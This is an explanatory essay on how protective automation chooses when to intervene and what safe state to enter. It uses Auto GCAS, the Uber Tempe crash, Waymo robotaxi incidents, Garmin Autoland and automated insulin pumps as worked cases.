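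The channel's authority should be no greater than the danger requires. Boeing's revised MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always counter it with the control column. Too little authority would also be dangerous, since an emergency brake that acts too gently may not save a pedestrian.

Sensors should agree before the channel takes drastic action. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of indicating danger when there is none, and the same chance of missing a real danger. If the sensors fail independently, the approximate chances of error are:

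| Sensors | Acts when it should not | Fails to act when it should |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, either can trigger action | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Two, both must agree | 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1,000 |
| Three, any two must agree | 3 in 1 million | 3 in 1 million |

Three sensors are much better than two unless two of them can fail together, as the A330's right-hand pair could. The revised MCAS compares its two sensors and switches off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, which is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

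Losing protection can be much more dangerous. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The readings disagreed, so the computers disconnected the autopilot and turned off the hard limit that prevents a stall. The crew pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died.

Occupants who can control the machine also need a switch that disconnects the automation. They have to know that the switch exists, recognise when to use it and still be able to control the machine afterwards. Hobbs and colleagues report that an off switch also helped fighter pilots to trust automatic ground collision avoidance. The equivalent for robotaxi passengers is a button that makes the car pull over, because they would gain nothing by switching off the emergency brakes.

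## Setting the point at which protection takes over

A monitor that can take control from a pilot or a planner needs a rule for when to do so. It must act early enough to prevent an accident, but not so early that it interrupts the task unnecessarily. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a form of run-time assurance for fighters, deliberately waits until almost the last moment.

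### How Auto GCAS works

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have fainted, become disoriented or fixed their attention on something else. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

Auto GCAS carries a digital map of ground heights and tracks the aircraft's position by satellite navigation. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with the map. The system does nothing until that path would only just clear the ground. It then takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control once the aircraft is clear. The pilot can override the system.

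Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a 2016 save. A student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor shouted "recover" over the radio. The aircraft rolled upright and climbed when the student was less than four seconds from death.

The system can wait this long only because it pulls so hard. At a constant speed v, an aircraft diving at an angle γ and pulling n times gravity loses a height of

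h = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

before it levels out. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 450 metres at 5 g but about 1,640 metres at 2 g. A system limited to 2 g would have to step in more than three times as high, often when the pilot was about to pull out anyway. What the occupant's body can stand therefore affects how often the system interrupts the task.

Even a 5 g pull-up is a lot for someone who has just fainted, but it is short. Popular Science reports two saves over a Nevada range, triggered at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. In both, the unconscious pilot regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped finish it.

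### Why the rescue ranks last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in this order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. It must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

A ground collision avoidance system exists only to prevent collisions, but its designers would rather it miss an activation than activate in error. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which explains an open-source version for small aircraft, gives the example of a system that cannot verify which way up the aircraft is. The system switches itself off, because a pull in the wrong direction could fly the aircraft into the ground.

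The second requirement gives the task priority over the rescue because, according to the project, pilots turn off systems that keep interfering and then lose their protection. Unneeded pull-ups can also distract or disorient a pilot, which creates a new danger.

Many light aircraft have terrain warning systems, which sound an alarm but leave the flying to the pilot. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, write that pilots often ignore or disable systems prone to false alarms, and that terrain crashes remain unacceptably common. After crashes in which pilots had turned off the warnings, US accident investigators asked for changes, and an industry committee came up with 16 options.

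The ranking therefore rests on a prediction about how pilots behave, not on a judgement that a completed attack is worth more than a pilot. If nobody could switch the system off, there would be much less reason to rank avoiding interference above rescue, though interference could still distract pilots or spoil a manoeuvre in combat.

### Saves and misses

The approach seems to have worked. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 incidents since late 2014 in which the system saved a total of 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. That is already more than the 10 lives the Air Force once expected it to save over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. The count is undated but appears beside text from about 2019, so the total may well be higher by now.

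The FAA VAIL Project reports no F-16 terrain crashes in the more than eight years since the system was installed. That claim depends on how investigators classify each crash, and the system could still fail to prevent one. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths in terrain crashes. Before entering service, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights with no failures, but tests cover only the situations that testers think of.

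The Air Force could have had these savings much earlier. Auto GCAS worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of a misleading analysis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so it could not give accident rates. With the hours added, the data showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated.

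### Limits for light aircraft

LeClair and colleagues at Blackbird Aerospace, funded by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), proposed a way to certify Auto GCAS for small propeller aircraft. Their roadmap is research, not FAA policy. It keeps the three military requirements and puts a number on each.

| Event | Definition | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation | The system works as designed but did not need to act | 1 in 1,000 en route |
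| Unresolved collision | The system tries to clear the terrain and fails | 1 in 1,000 |
| Induced collision risk | An erroneous activation creates a danger that was not there before | 1 in 10,000 near airports, 1 in 100,000 en route |

For aircraft that fly continuously at about 500 feet over mountains, the roadmap allows up to one nuisance activation in 10 hours. It also requires nuisance activations to be harmless even if the pilot does nothing, a requirement the Columbus shuttle's sudden stop would not meet.

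The limits are 10 to 100 times stricter for creating a danger than for failing to remove one, which follows from ranking "do no harm" first. LeClair and colleagues borrowed them from the FAA's guidance for systems that prevent collisions between aircraft, and this causes some trouble with units. US general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019. One failure to clear terrain per 1,000 hours, read as a crash rate, would be about a hundred times worse. The one-in-1,000 figure makes sense only as the chance that the system fails when an aircraft needs it, and LeClair and colleagues do argue in those terms in parts of the roadmap.

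The en-route limit on induced risk, one event in 100,000 hours, is also looser than it looks, because fatal accidents in general aviation are about as frequent. If every event ended in a fatal crash, the system would roughly double the number of fatal accidents. The proposal therefore relies on pilots noticing an erroneous activation and disconnecting the system. They could probably do that on a clear day, but in cloud they would first have to check their instruments to find out whether there was really a mountain ahead.

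Light aircraft also need a different trigger. Their autopilots generally stay below 2 g and their engines lack the power for a steep climb, but they fly slowly enough to turn away. The software can test a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn, and intervene only when the last available escape route is about to be lost. LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable to step in for a disoriented civilian pilot 4 to 10 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could begin.

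The existing standard for terrain warnings allows alarms far earlier. In a cruise descent of 2,000 feet per minute, an alarm may sound with 31 seconds left, and in a very shallow descent, with more than two minutes left. Every activation in the flight tests, including those the test pilots called nuisances, satisfied the standard's rule against unnecessary alarms.

Those tests covered 53 flights and 61.3 hours, and the system avoided the terrain in re-creations of several real accidents. They also exposed critical deficiencies in the NASA software. Even with no nuisance activations, 61 hours of flight could show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 20 hours, which is far higher than 1 in 1,000. LeClair and colleagues accept that certification would need large numbers of randomised simulations.

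The system in the roadmap hands back control differently from the fighter version. An F-16 pilot wants control back at once to continue the mission. A private pilot who has just nearly hit a mountain may still be confused, so by default the aircraft keeps climbing on the heading it had when the danger ended until the pilot disconnects the autopilot. LeClair and colleagues advise against levelling off because the aircraft might still be below the next ridge.

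### The risk ratio

Engineers can combine a system's rescues, failures and mistakes into a risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. (LeClair and colleagues turn the fraction upside down in one sentence, but their equation has it the right way round.) The collisions that still happen with the system are of three kinds:

risk ratio = (not preventable + unresolved + induced) / collisions without the system

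Suppose a fleet would have 10 collisions without the system. With it, two still happen because they are outside what the system can prevent, for example because it switches off when the landing gear is down. It tries and fails to prevent one more, and it causes half a collision on average. The ratio is

(2 + 1 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.35

so the fleet has 65 per cent fewer collisions.

Suppose that the system triggers so early that pilots switch it off on 40 per cent of flights, and that those flights are no more dangerous than the rest. The ratio for the whole fleet becomes 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.61. A version that triggers later might fail to prevent two collisions instead of one, which gives a ratio of 0.45. If pilots leave that version on, it prevents more deaths despite being less capable. This is the best argument for ranking non-interference above rescue, and it depends on how many pilots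 would switch off the earlier-triggering version.

A good ratio can also hide a serious fault, because the people a system kills are usually not the people it would have saved. The passengers on the two 737 MAX flights were in no danger until a protective function pushed the nose down. LeClair and colleagues cite that aircraft as the reason designers must treat minimising induced collisions as a separate goal, however many collisions the system prevents.

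### Nuisance activations against missed activations

Any protective function that works from uncertain data has to trade one kind of error for the other. If a false activation costs F and a missed one costs M, acting is worthwhile when the probability of danger p satisfies

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real danger is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should act when the probability of danger reaches 1 in 1,000. If the designers then decide that false alarms are ten times as bad as they had assumed, the threshold rises to about 1 in 100. The system will no longer act on dangers with probabilities between those two values, although nobody has changed the rule that safety comes first.

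### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, with an operator behind the wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
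|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or keep to the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Placed her fully in the car's path, with no room to steer, and began a one-second wait |
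| 0.2 | 41 | Ended the wait, sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengaged when the operator turned the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her movement, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was crossing. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The wait at 1.2 seconds was deliberate. When avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, Uber's software held off for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber called this "action suppression" and told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. This was reasonable, since false braking has injured test drivers at other companies.

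If the car could still avoid a collision after that second, it braked up to those limits. If not, it only slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Together, the wait and the limit on how fast braking could build up removed almost all the benefit of braking, though each setting might have seemed tolerable to the engineers who chose it. The car hit her at 39 mph. In a rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds, removing only the wait would have reduced that to about 30 mph. Removing only the limit, with braking at 7 m/s², would have reduced it to about 37 mph, and removing both would have reduced it to about 17 mph.

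Auto GCAS also waits in order to avoid nuisance activations, but it calculates how long it can wait and still recover the aircraft. Uber's system waited one second whether or not the car could still stop afterwards.

Uber relied on the operator to intervene while the software waited, but the software gave no alert when the wait began. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

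The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

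After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking system available, kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and allowed hard braking to reduce an impact. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. If so, Uber could have avoided this crash without accepting many more false alarms, because better tracking reduces both false alarms and missed hazards, while moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

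### Waymo's assertive driving

Waymo's cars used to be known for driving timidly. By late 2025 they were pulling away the moment a light turned green and changing lanes in tunnels, and police in San Bruno, California, stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the change was intentional. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive" and needed to do so to expand in San Francisco.

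Ludwick also argued that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. A Waymo stuck behind a delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get round it, as most human drivers would. There is a safety reason for this as well as a commercial one, since too much caution can also cause crashes. Waymo reports that its cars have 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. But that average could stay just as good even if the cars got worse at handling one rare and dangerous situation.

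### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or holding out its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Five happened after Waymo told the district in writing on 5 November that software updates were in place, according to a letter from the district quoted in School Bus Fleet.

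Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused the district's request to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, which Waymo said it had finished updating on 17 November. The violations continued, and Austin's count had reached 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026). Talk1370 reported another violation on 25 March.

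In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified came after the update. The update therefore did not solve the problem, though it did not necessarily make things worse, because the agency's count may cover a longer period after the update than before it. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

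It is not known whether the assertive tuning contributed to the defect, and Bindley's article does not link the two. The defect does concern a threshold, however. Reuters describes cars that slowed or stopped before passing buses, so they had often responded to the bus but then moved off too soon.

In one case a person made the decision. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

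The car's first response was right, but a single wrong answer was enough to let it proceed. Waymo could have required both the answer and the camera images to indicate that the signals were off. Some cars would then have waited behind buses longer than necessary, the sort of delay the company was trying to reduce elsewhere.

### Who pays for each error

In all these systems, pressure to perform the task affected the settings without anyone having to say that the task came first. This pressure can delay the trigger, raise the certainty required, weaken the response or release the vehicle sooner.

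Setting the threshold from complaints does the least damage when the same person bears the consequences of both unneeded and missed activations. A fighter pilot has to put up with unneeded automatic pull-ups but can die if the system misses a necessary one, so pilots' complaints are a fairly good guide to where the threshold should be. A robotaxi company hears about unnecessary stops every day from riders and other drivers, and loses money on them. Missed activations are rare and mostly endanger people outside the car, such as Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by an Uber test vehicle in 2018, or a child stepping off a bus. A company that tunes its software mainly on complaints will therefore tend to set the threshold too high.

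The law already settles the trade-off for school buses by requiring drivers to stay stopped while the signals are on, however long the queue behind them. The software still needs a threshold for how likely it must be that the signals are off before the vehicle moves, and waiting by mistake delays the trip by perhaps a minute.

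## Choosing a safe state when the trip cannot continue

A protective function that takes over a driverless car nearly always stops it. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car typically pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. It may do this because a sensor has failed, the weather has become too bad, or the software cannot interpret what is ahead.

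*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) describes the assumption behind stopping the car, that a car that moves less is less likely to have an accident. That is usually true, but it depends on other people being able to cope with a stationary car. The SAE definition mentions only crashes, so a car that stops in rising water with a rider inside could satisfy it. Germany's Road Traffic Act has a better definition, which requires the car to stop in the safest place possible to protect its occupants, other road users and third parties.

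### Rail crossings

On 17 November 2026, a Waymo stopped on trolley tracks in downtown San Diego. It reversed off the tracks with the gates down and the warning lights flashing, and broke through a gate arm, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. No train hit it. The Machine Record does not mention whether anyone was aboard and includes no reply from Waymo.

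Reversing through the gate was the right response. Rail safety campaigners tell trapped drivers to do the same, because the arms break easily and a train can rarely stop in time. A planner with a hard constraint against driving through a closed gate would have kept the car on the tracks. The mistake was stopping there. A rule against entering a crossing until there is room on the far side would prevent many such stops.

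In Phoenix, a Waymo with a rider aboard drove onto light-rail tracks. IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* reports that the rider got out of the stopped car as trains approached from both directions. The empty car then continued along the tracks. SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks* reports that Waymo told CBS News safety was its top priority but did not explain what had happened.

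On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped between the barrier and the tracks, and a train passed inches away while the barrier arm rested on the car's roof. Waymo told The Independent that its cars had safely crossed railways millions of times (*Terrifying moment Waymo stops between railway tracks and stop arm*, 2026). That suggests such stops are rare, but it isn't evidence that the cars respond well when one happens.

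### Work zones and floods

Elliot Slade and his fiancé were riding on Highway 101 near San Francisco in May 2026 when their Waymo drove through a line of cones into a construction zone and sped up. Highway patrol officers chased it, shouting at it to stop. The car eventually left the zone and took an exit into a residential area, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Slade said they had feared for their lives.

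This car endangered its riders by continuing, but an immediate stop might have left them among construction vehicles. It would probably have been safest to slow to a crawl and then stop wherever the officers directed.

Waymo suspended freeway rides that month and later recalled the software in almost 4,000 cars. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. Freeway rides resumed later in the year. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into another closure on the same highway, and the next day one tried to pass patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

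California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Neither Potter nor the Associated Press reports whether the cars in November had riders aboard.

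Withdrawing a fleet from freeways is also a kind of safe state, and it protects riders better than an emergency stop because it takes effect before they get in a vehicle.

The same applies to floods. SFist, summarising a CNN investigation, reported that one passenger had to climb out through a window after a Waymo drove into floodwater. After several flooding incidents, Waymo issued a separate recall of nearly 4,000 vehicles and restricted service in severe weather. It told CNN that the incidents in the investigation, which included many kinds besides flooding, were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

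The US National Weather Service warns that a foot of moving water can carry away most cars. A car that detects water around its wheels should therefore back out the way it came. If it can't, it should unlock the doors and lower the windows at once, because water pressure can hold a door shut and electric windows may fail.

### Riders under attack

Late one night in May 2026, two vandals attacked a Waymo in San Francisco and shattered its windscreen while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. Barmann (2026) writes in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that for about ten minutes, Watson could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. Watson thought his life was in danger. Waymo later refused to give him the video, saying he had no proper legal justification for requesting it.

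Anyone can hold a robotaxi in place by standing in front of it, because every car in the fleet yields to people in the road. A human driver might also yield, but an attacker cannot be sure of that.

Letting the car push through people would be dangerous. Its software could mistake a drunk reveller for an attacker, and even at walking pace a car can crush someone who falls. The car can more safely reverse away if the road behind is clear. It can also sound the horn, keep the doors locked, call the police and announce over a loudspeaker that it is recording. If attackers block both ends, the rider still has to wait for the police, and stronger glass would help.

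### Riders who do not wake up

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride in Los Angeles and woke when firefighters opened the door, nearly an hour after the trip ended. A remote assistant had repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers and then called 911. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. Officials in Austin said San Francisco had 250 in 2025.

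Only about 3 per cent of the Austin calls ended with a trip to hospital. Under the rule for [nuisance and missed activations](#), calling an ambulance is worthwhile if a missed emergency is more than

0.97 / 0.03 ≈ 32

times as bad as a wasted call. That is almost certainly true when the emergency is a heart attack, which is how Austin dispatchers treat a call if the assistant cannot tell whether the rider is breathing. But each wasted call ties up a crew that someone else may need. A cabin sensor that detects breathing would let staff call sooner for people who are ill and less often for people who are asleep. Waymo told CNN that it had reduced the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than half.

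A stopped car may also be the wrong place for a sick rider. In December 2025, a woman on her way to a San Francisco hospital gave birth in the back of a Waymo. A remote assistant called 911, but the car kept going and reached the hospital before the ambulance reached the car. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, argues that its cars can be safer in an emergency than a taxi whose driver does not know how to respond. That may be true if the rider is conscious and already going to a hospital, but the argument is less convincing for someone who collapses alone.

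### Many cars stopping at once

One car stopped at the kerb is rarely a problem, but a shared cause can stop dozens of cars at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, people had to move more than 60 Waymos, some of which were blocking emergency crews. Waymo told Fortune (2025) that its cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but that the scale of the outage had created unusual conditions. It said most riders had completed their trips before the cars pulled over or returned to depots.

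On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars, some of which ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). An electric car in a minimal risk condition therefore cannot remain stable indefinitely. Its battery also powers the heating, the lights and the link to remote staff.

### Letting people direct the car

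Tandon and colleagues collected 11 public reports of problems with driverless vehicles between 2022 and 2026. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. In another, cars that pulled over in Austin because of severe weather partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In a third, a vehicle stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance.

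These cases show that stopping can cause harm, but not how often, because nobody counted the stops that went well. Some cases involved no stop, such as one in which a car drove away from police. None of the 11 summaries describes an injured rider. The survey also attributes the injuries of the pedestrian dragged by a Cruise robotaxi in 2023 to a sudden stop. But the dragging was caused by the car pulling over, which is a standard part of reaching a minimal risk condition.

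The survey mainly proposes letting people on the scene tell the car what to do. One system recognised traffic controllers' gestures about 97 per cent of the time and responded in 0.625 seconds, though only under controlled conditions. Other researchers are teaching planners to follow spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb". Tandon and colleagues also want cars to use official data on road closures. This might have helped on Highway 101, but few areas publish such data yet.

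An attacker could direct a car that obeys strangers. The survey recommends that software estimate both what a gesture means and whether the person making it has the authority to direct traffic. Even when the person has that authority, the car should follow an instruction only if it is safe, because an officer might wave it forward without noticing a child behind a van.

Remote staff can advise the car while it does the driving, which is called remote assistance, or drive it themselves, which is called teleoperation. A delayed or broken connection is much more dangerous in teleoperation. According to the survey, one company has about 70 remote operators available at a time. That may be enough on a normal day, but a city-wide blackout could produce more requests than they can answer.

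### Emergency autoland

An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its safe state may be many miles away. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020 on a small turboprop, can take the aircraft there if the pilot is incapacitated. It works in five steps:

1. A passenger presses a guarded button in the cockpit, or the system activates itself when it detects that the pilot may be unable to fly.
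2. The software compares the airports within range, taking account of runway length, weather, terrain and fuel, and picks one.
3. It sends an emergency signal and uses a synthetic voice to tell air traffic controllers where the aircraft will land and when, so that they can clear other traffic.
4. The cockpit screens show passengers a map, the destination and the time to landing, and a voice explains what is happening. The passengers do not have to fly or talk to controllers.
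5. The aircraft lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down its engine, so that nobody walks into a turning propeller. The screens then show how to open the door.

A pilot who recovers can disconnect the system at any time.

Autoland completed its first real emergency landing on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots put on oxygen masks, Autoland activated automatically, and they left it on because they were dealing with mountains and icing. It landed the aircraft near Denver. During the flight, its synthetic voice wrongly told controllers that the pilot was incapacitated.

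The landing is good evidence that the system can activate, choose an airport and land outside tests. Two capable pilots were ready to take over, so it doesn't show how frightened passengers would cope.

A driverless car could likewise choose a destination before it needs one. It could keep an updated list of acceptable stopping places ahead and enter a rail crossing or a tunnel only if it expects to reach the next place on the list. This resembles the safe set in run-time assurance, except that the monitor checks whether the car can reach a good place to stop, not merely whether it can stop.

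### Evacuating the wounded

A wounded soldier being carried by a robot may be in the greatest danger when the robot stops. Drones watch much of the front in Ukraine, so a vehicle that stops in the open is an easy target. The soldier may also be bleeding and unable to climb out.

In November 2025, Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion published an account of rescuing a wounded soldier stuck behind Russian lines for 33 days. After several failed attempts, its operators sent a remotely driven ground robot called MAUL, which carries one person in an armoured capsule. The robot travelled 64 kilometres in almost six hours, including 37 kilometres with a wheel damaged by a mine. A robotaxi with similar damage ought to pull over, but if MAUL had stopped, the soldier might well have died. This is one success, and armies have less reason to publicise evacuations that fail.

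The uncrewed aircraft in the 2026 trials face a similar choice if jamming cuts their radio link. Civilian drones typically hover, land or return to where they took off. Hovering uses up the battery and exposes the patient, while landing at once could leave them alone in a minefield. Returning to the pick-up point takes them back into danger. Continuing to the hospital is usually better if the aircraft can navigate without the link. Gentle flight [may matter less](#) than speed when someone is under fire.

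Commanders therefore need to choose the response before each flight, taking account of the route and the patient's condition. A stable patient might be able to wait in a sheltered landing place, but one with internal bleeding probably cannot.

### A procedure for choosing

Designers can begin by listing the safe states available to the vehicle and the conditions in which each would harm the occupant. For a robotaxi, the list might start like this:

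| Safe state | Where it may harm the rider | What to try instead | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Rail tracks, floodwater, motorways | Crawl to a shoulder, side street or exit | Vehicle |
| Stop at the kerb | Near attackers, or when the rider is seriously ill | Drive to a police station or hospital | Vehicle, remote staff or rider |
| Crawl to an exit | Among road workers, or with failing brakes | Stop away from moving vehicles | Vehicle or remote staff |
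| Let the rider out | Motorways, or with attackers outside | Keep the doors locked and move away | Rider, or vehicle in fire or flood |

Designers rank the car's options in each situation by the risk to everyone affected, since a rider's safety does not justify driving into road workers. Minor traffic rules should rank below that risk, so that a car trapped on a railway crossing will break through the gate rather than stay on the tracks.

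The vehicle has to decide alone when there are only seconds to act. At American rail crossings, the lights generally start flashing at least 20 seconds before a train arrives, which leaves little time to consult anyone. Remote staff can decide when there are minutes to act. They can be wrong, as in the Austin school-bus case, so the vehicle should still refuse instructions that would cause a collision.

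Riders know things that the cameras may miss, such as chest pain or a threat from someone outside. They should be able to sound the horn, ask for a hospital and get out, but not order the car to drive at people. If the rider is asleep or unconscious, remote staff decide.

Each safe state also needs a time limit. Suppose that waiting in a motorway lane carries a risk r of serious harm per minute, and that crawling to the next exit carries a one-off risk m. Waiting is safer only if help will arrive within

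T = m / r

minutes. With an invented r of 1 in 100,000 and m of 1 in 10,000, T is 10 minutes. If the tow truck will take 45 minutes, as it did on the Miami on-ramp, the car should leave at once. If nobody knows how long help will take, the car can wait 10 minutes and then leave. Its total risk will then be at most twice that of the best choice in hindsight.

On rail tracks or in rising water, r is so high that the limit is effectively zero. At a quiet kerb, the limit may be hours for a healthy rider but only a minute or two for one who does not answer and may not be breathing.

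## A worked medical case: pumps that dose insulin automatically

An insulin pump has no safe state that it can stay in for hours. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so stopping the pump for long endangers them. Too much insulin endangers them sooner.

An automatic system has three parts. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes. A controller, which is software on the pump or a phone, predicts future glucose levels and calculates a dose. The pump delivers the insulin under the skin, partly as a steady trickle (basal insulin) and partly as larger single doses (boluses) for meals and corrections. Control-IQ, a widely used controller, runs on Tandem Diabetes Care's pumps.

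### Fast harm and slow harm

Holding glucose near a target, which is a pump's task, also protects the wearer's health over the long term, whereas a robotaxi's task of reaching a destination does little for the rider's health. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* that persistently high glucose raises the long-term risk of damage to large and small blood vessels. Over years, it can lead to blindness or kidney failure. Low glucose deprives the brain of fuel. According to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, lows that last two to four hours may lead to seizures, and a severe one can kill someone overnight.

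Doctors usually handle this with a limit. They want a patient's glucose to be between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 70 per cent of the time, and below 70 mg/dL less than 4 per cent of the time. This limit works like the probability limit in a car's planner.

Four per cent of a day is about 58 minutes. A patient who has one three-hour low every fourth night averages 45 minutes a day and meets the goal, although each of those lows is long enough to cause a seizure. The goal therefore also needs a limit on how long or how deep any single low may be.

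### From a reading to a dose

A controller can hold back insulin, but it can't remove insulin that is already under the skin, where it keeps working for several hours. Most of the protection therefore has to come before the dose. The basic correction is

dose = (glucose − target) / sensitivity − active insulin

where sensitivity is how far one unit lowers the wearer's glucose, and active insulin is the part of earlier doses that has yet to act.

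Suppose the sensor reads 220 mg/dL, the target is 120 and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The correction is (220 − 120) / 50 = 2 units. If 1.5 units from earlier doses are still active, the pump should give only 0.5. A controller that ignored the active insulin would give all 2 units. The 3.5 units then active would lower glucose by 175, to about 45. At that level, many people become confused and some pass out. If the pump normally delivers 1 unit of basal insulin an hour, it would have to stop for 90 minutes to offset the extra 1.5 units, and glucose might still dip before the pause took effect.

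A higher glucose target also protects the patient. If one unit actually lowers this person's glucose by 70, the 2 units active after a correct dose will take them to 80 instead of 120, still an acceptable level. With a target of 90, the same error would have caused a low. The controller in *Dynamic Insulin Basal Needs Estimation and Parameters Adjustment in Type 1 Diabetes* targets the middle of a range set by the patient or doctor, so a range of 70 to 170 gives a target of 120.

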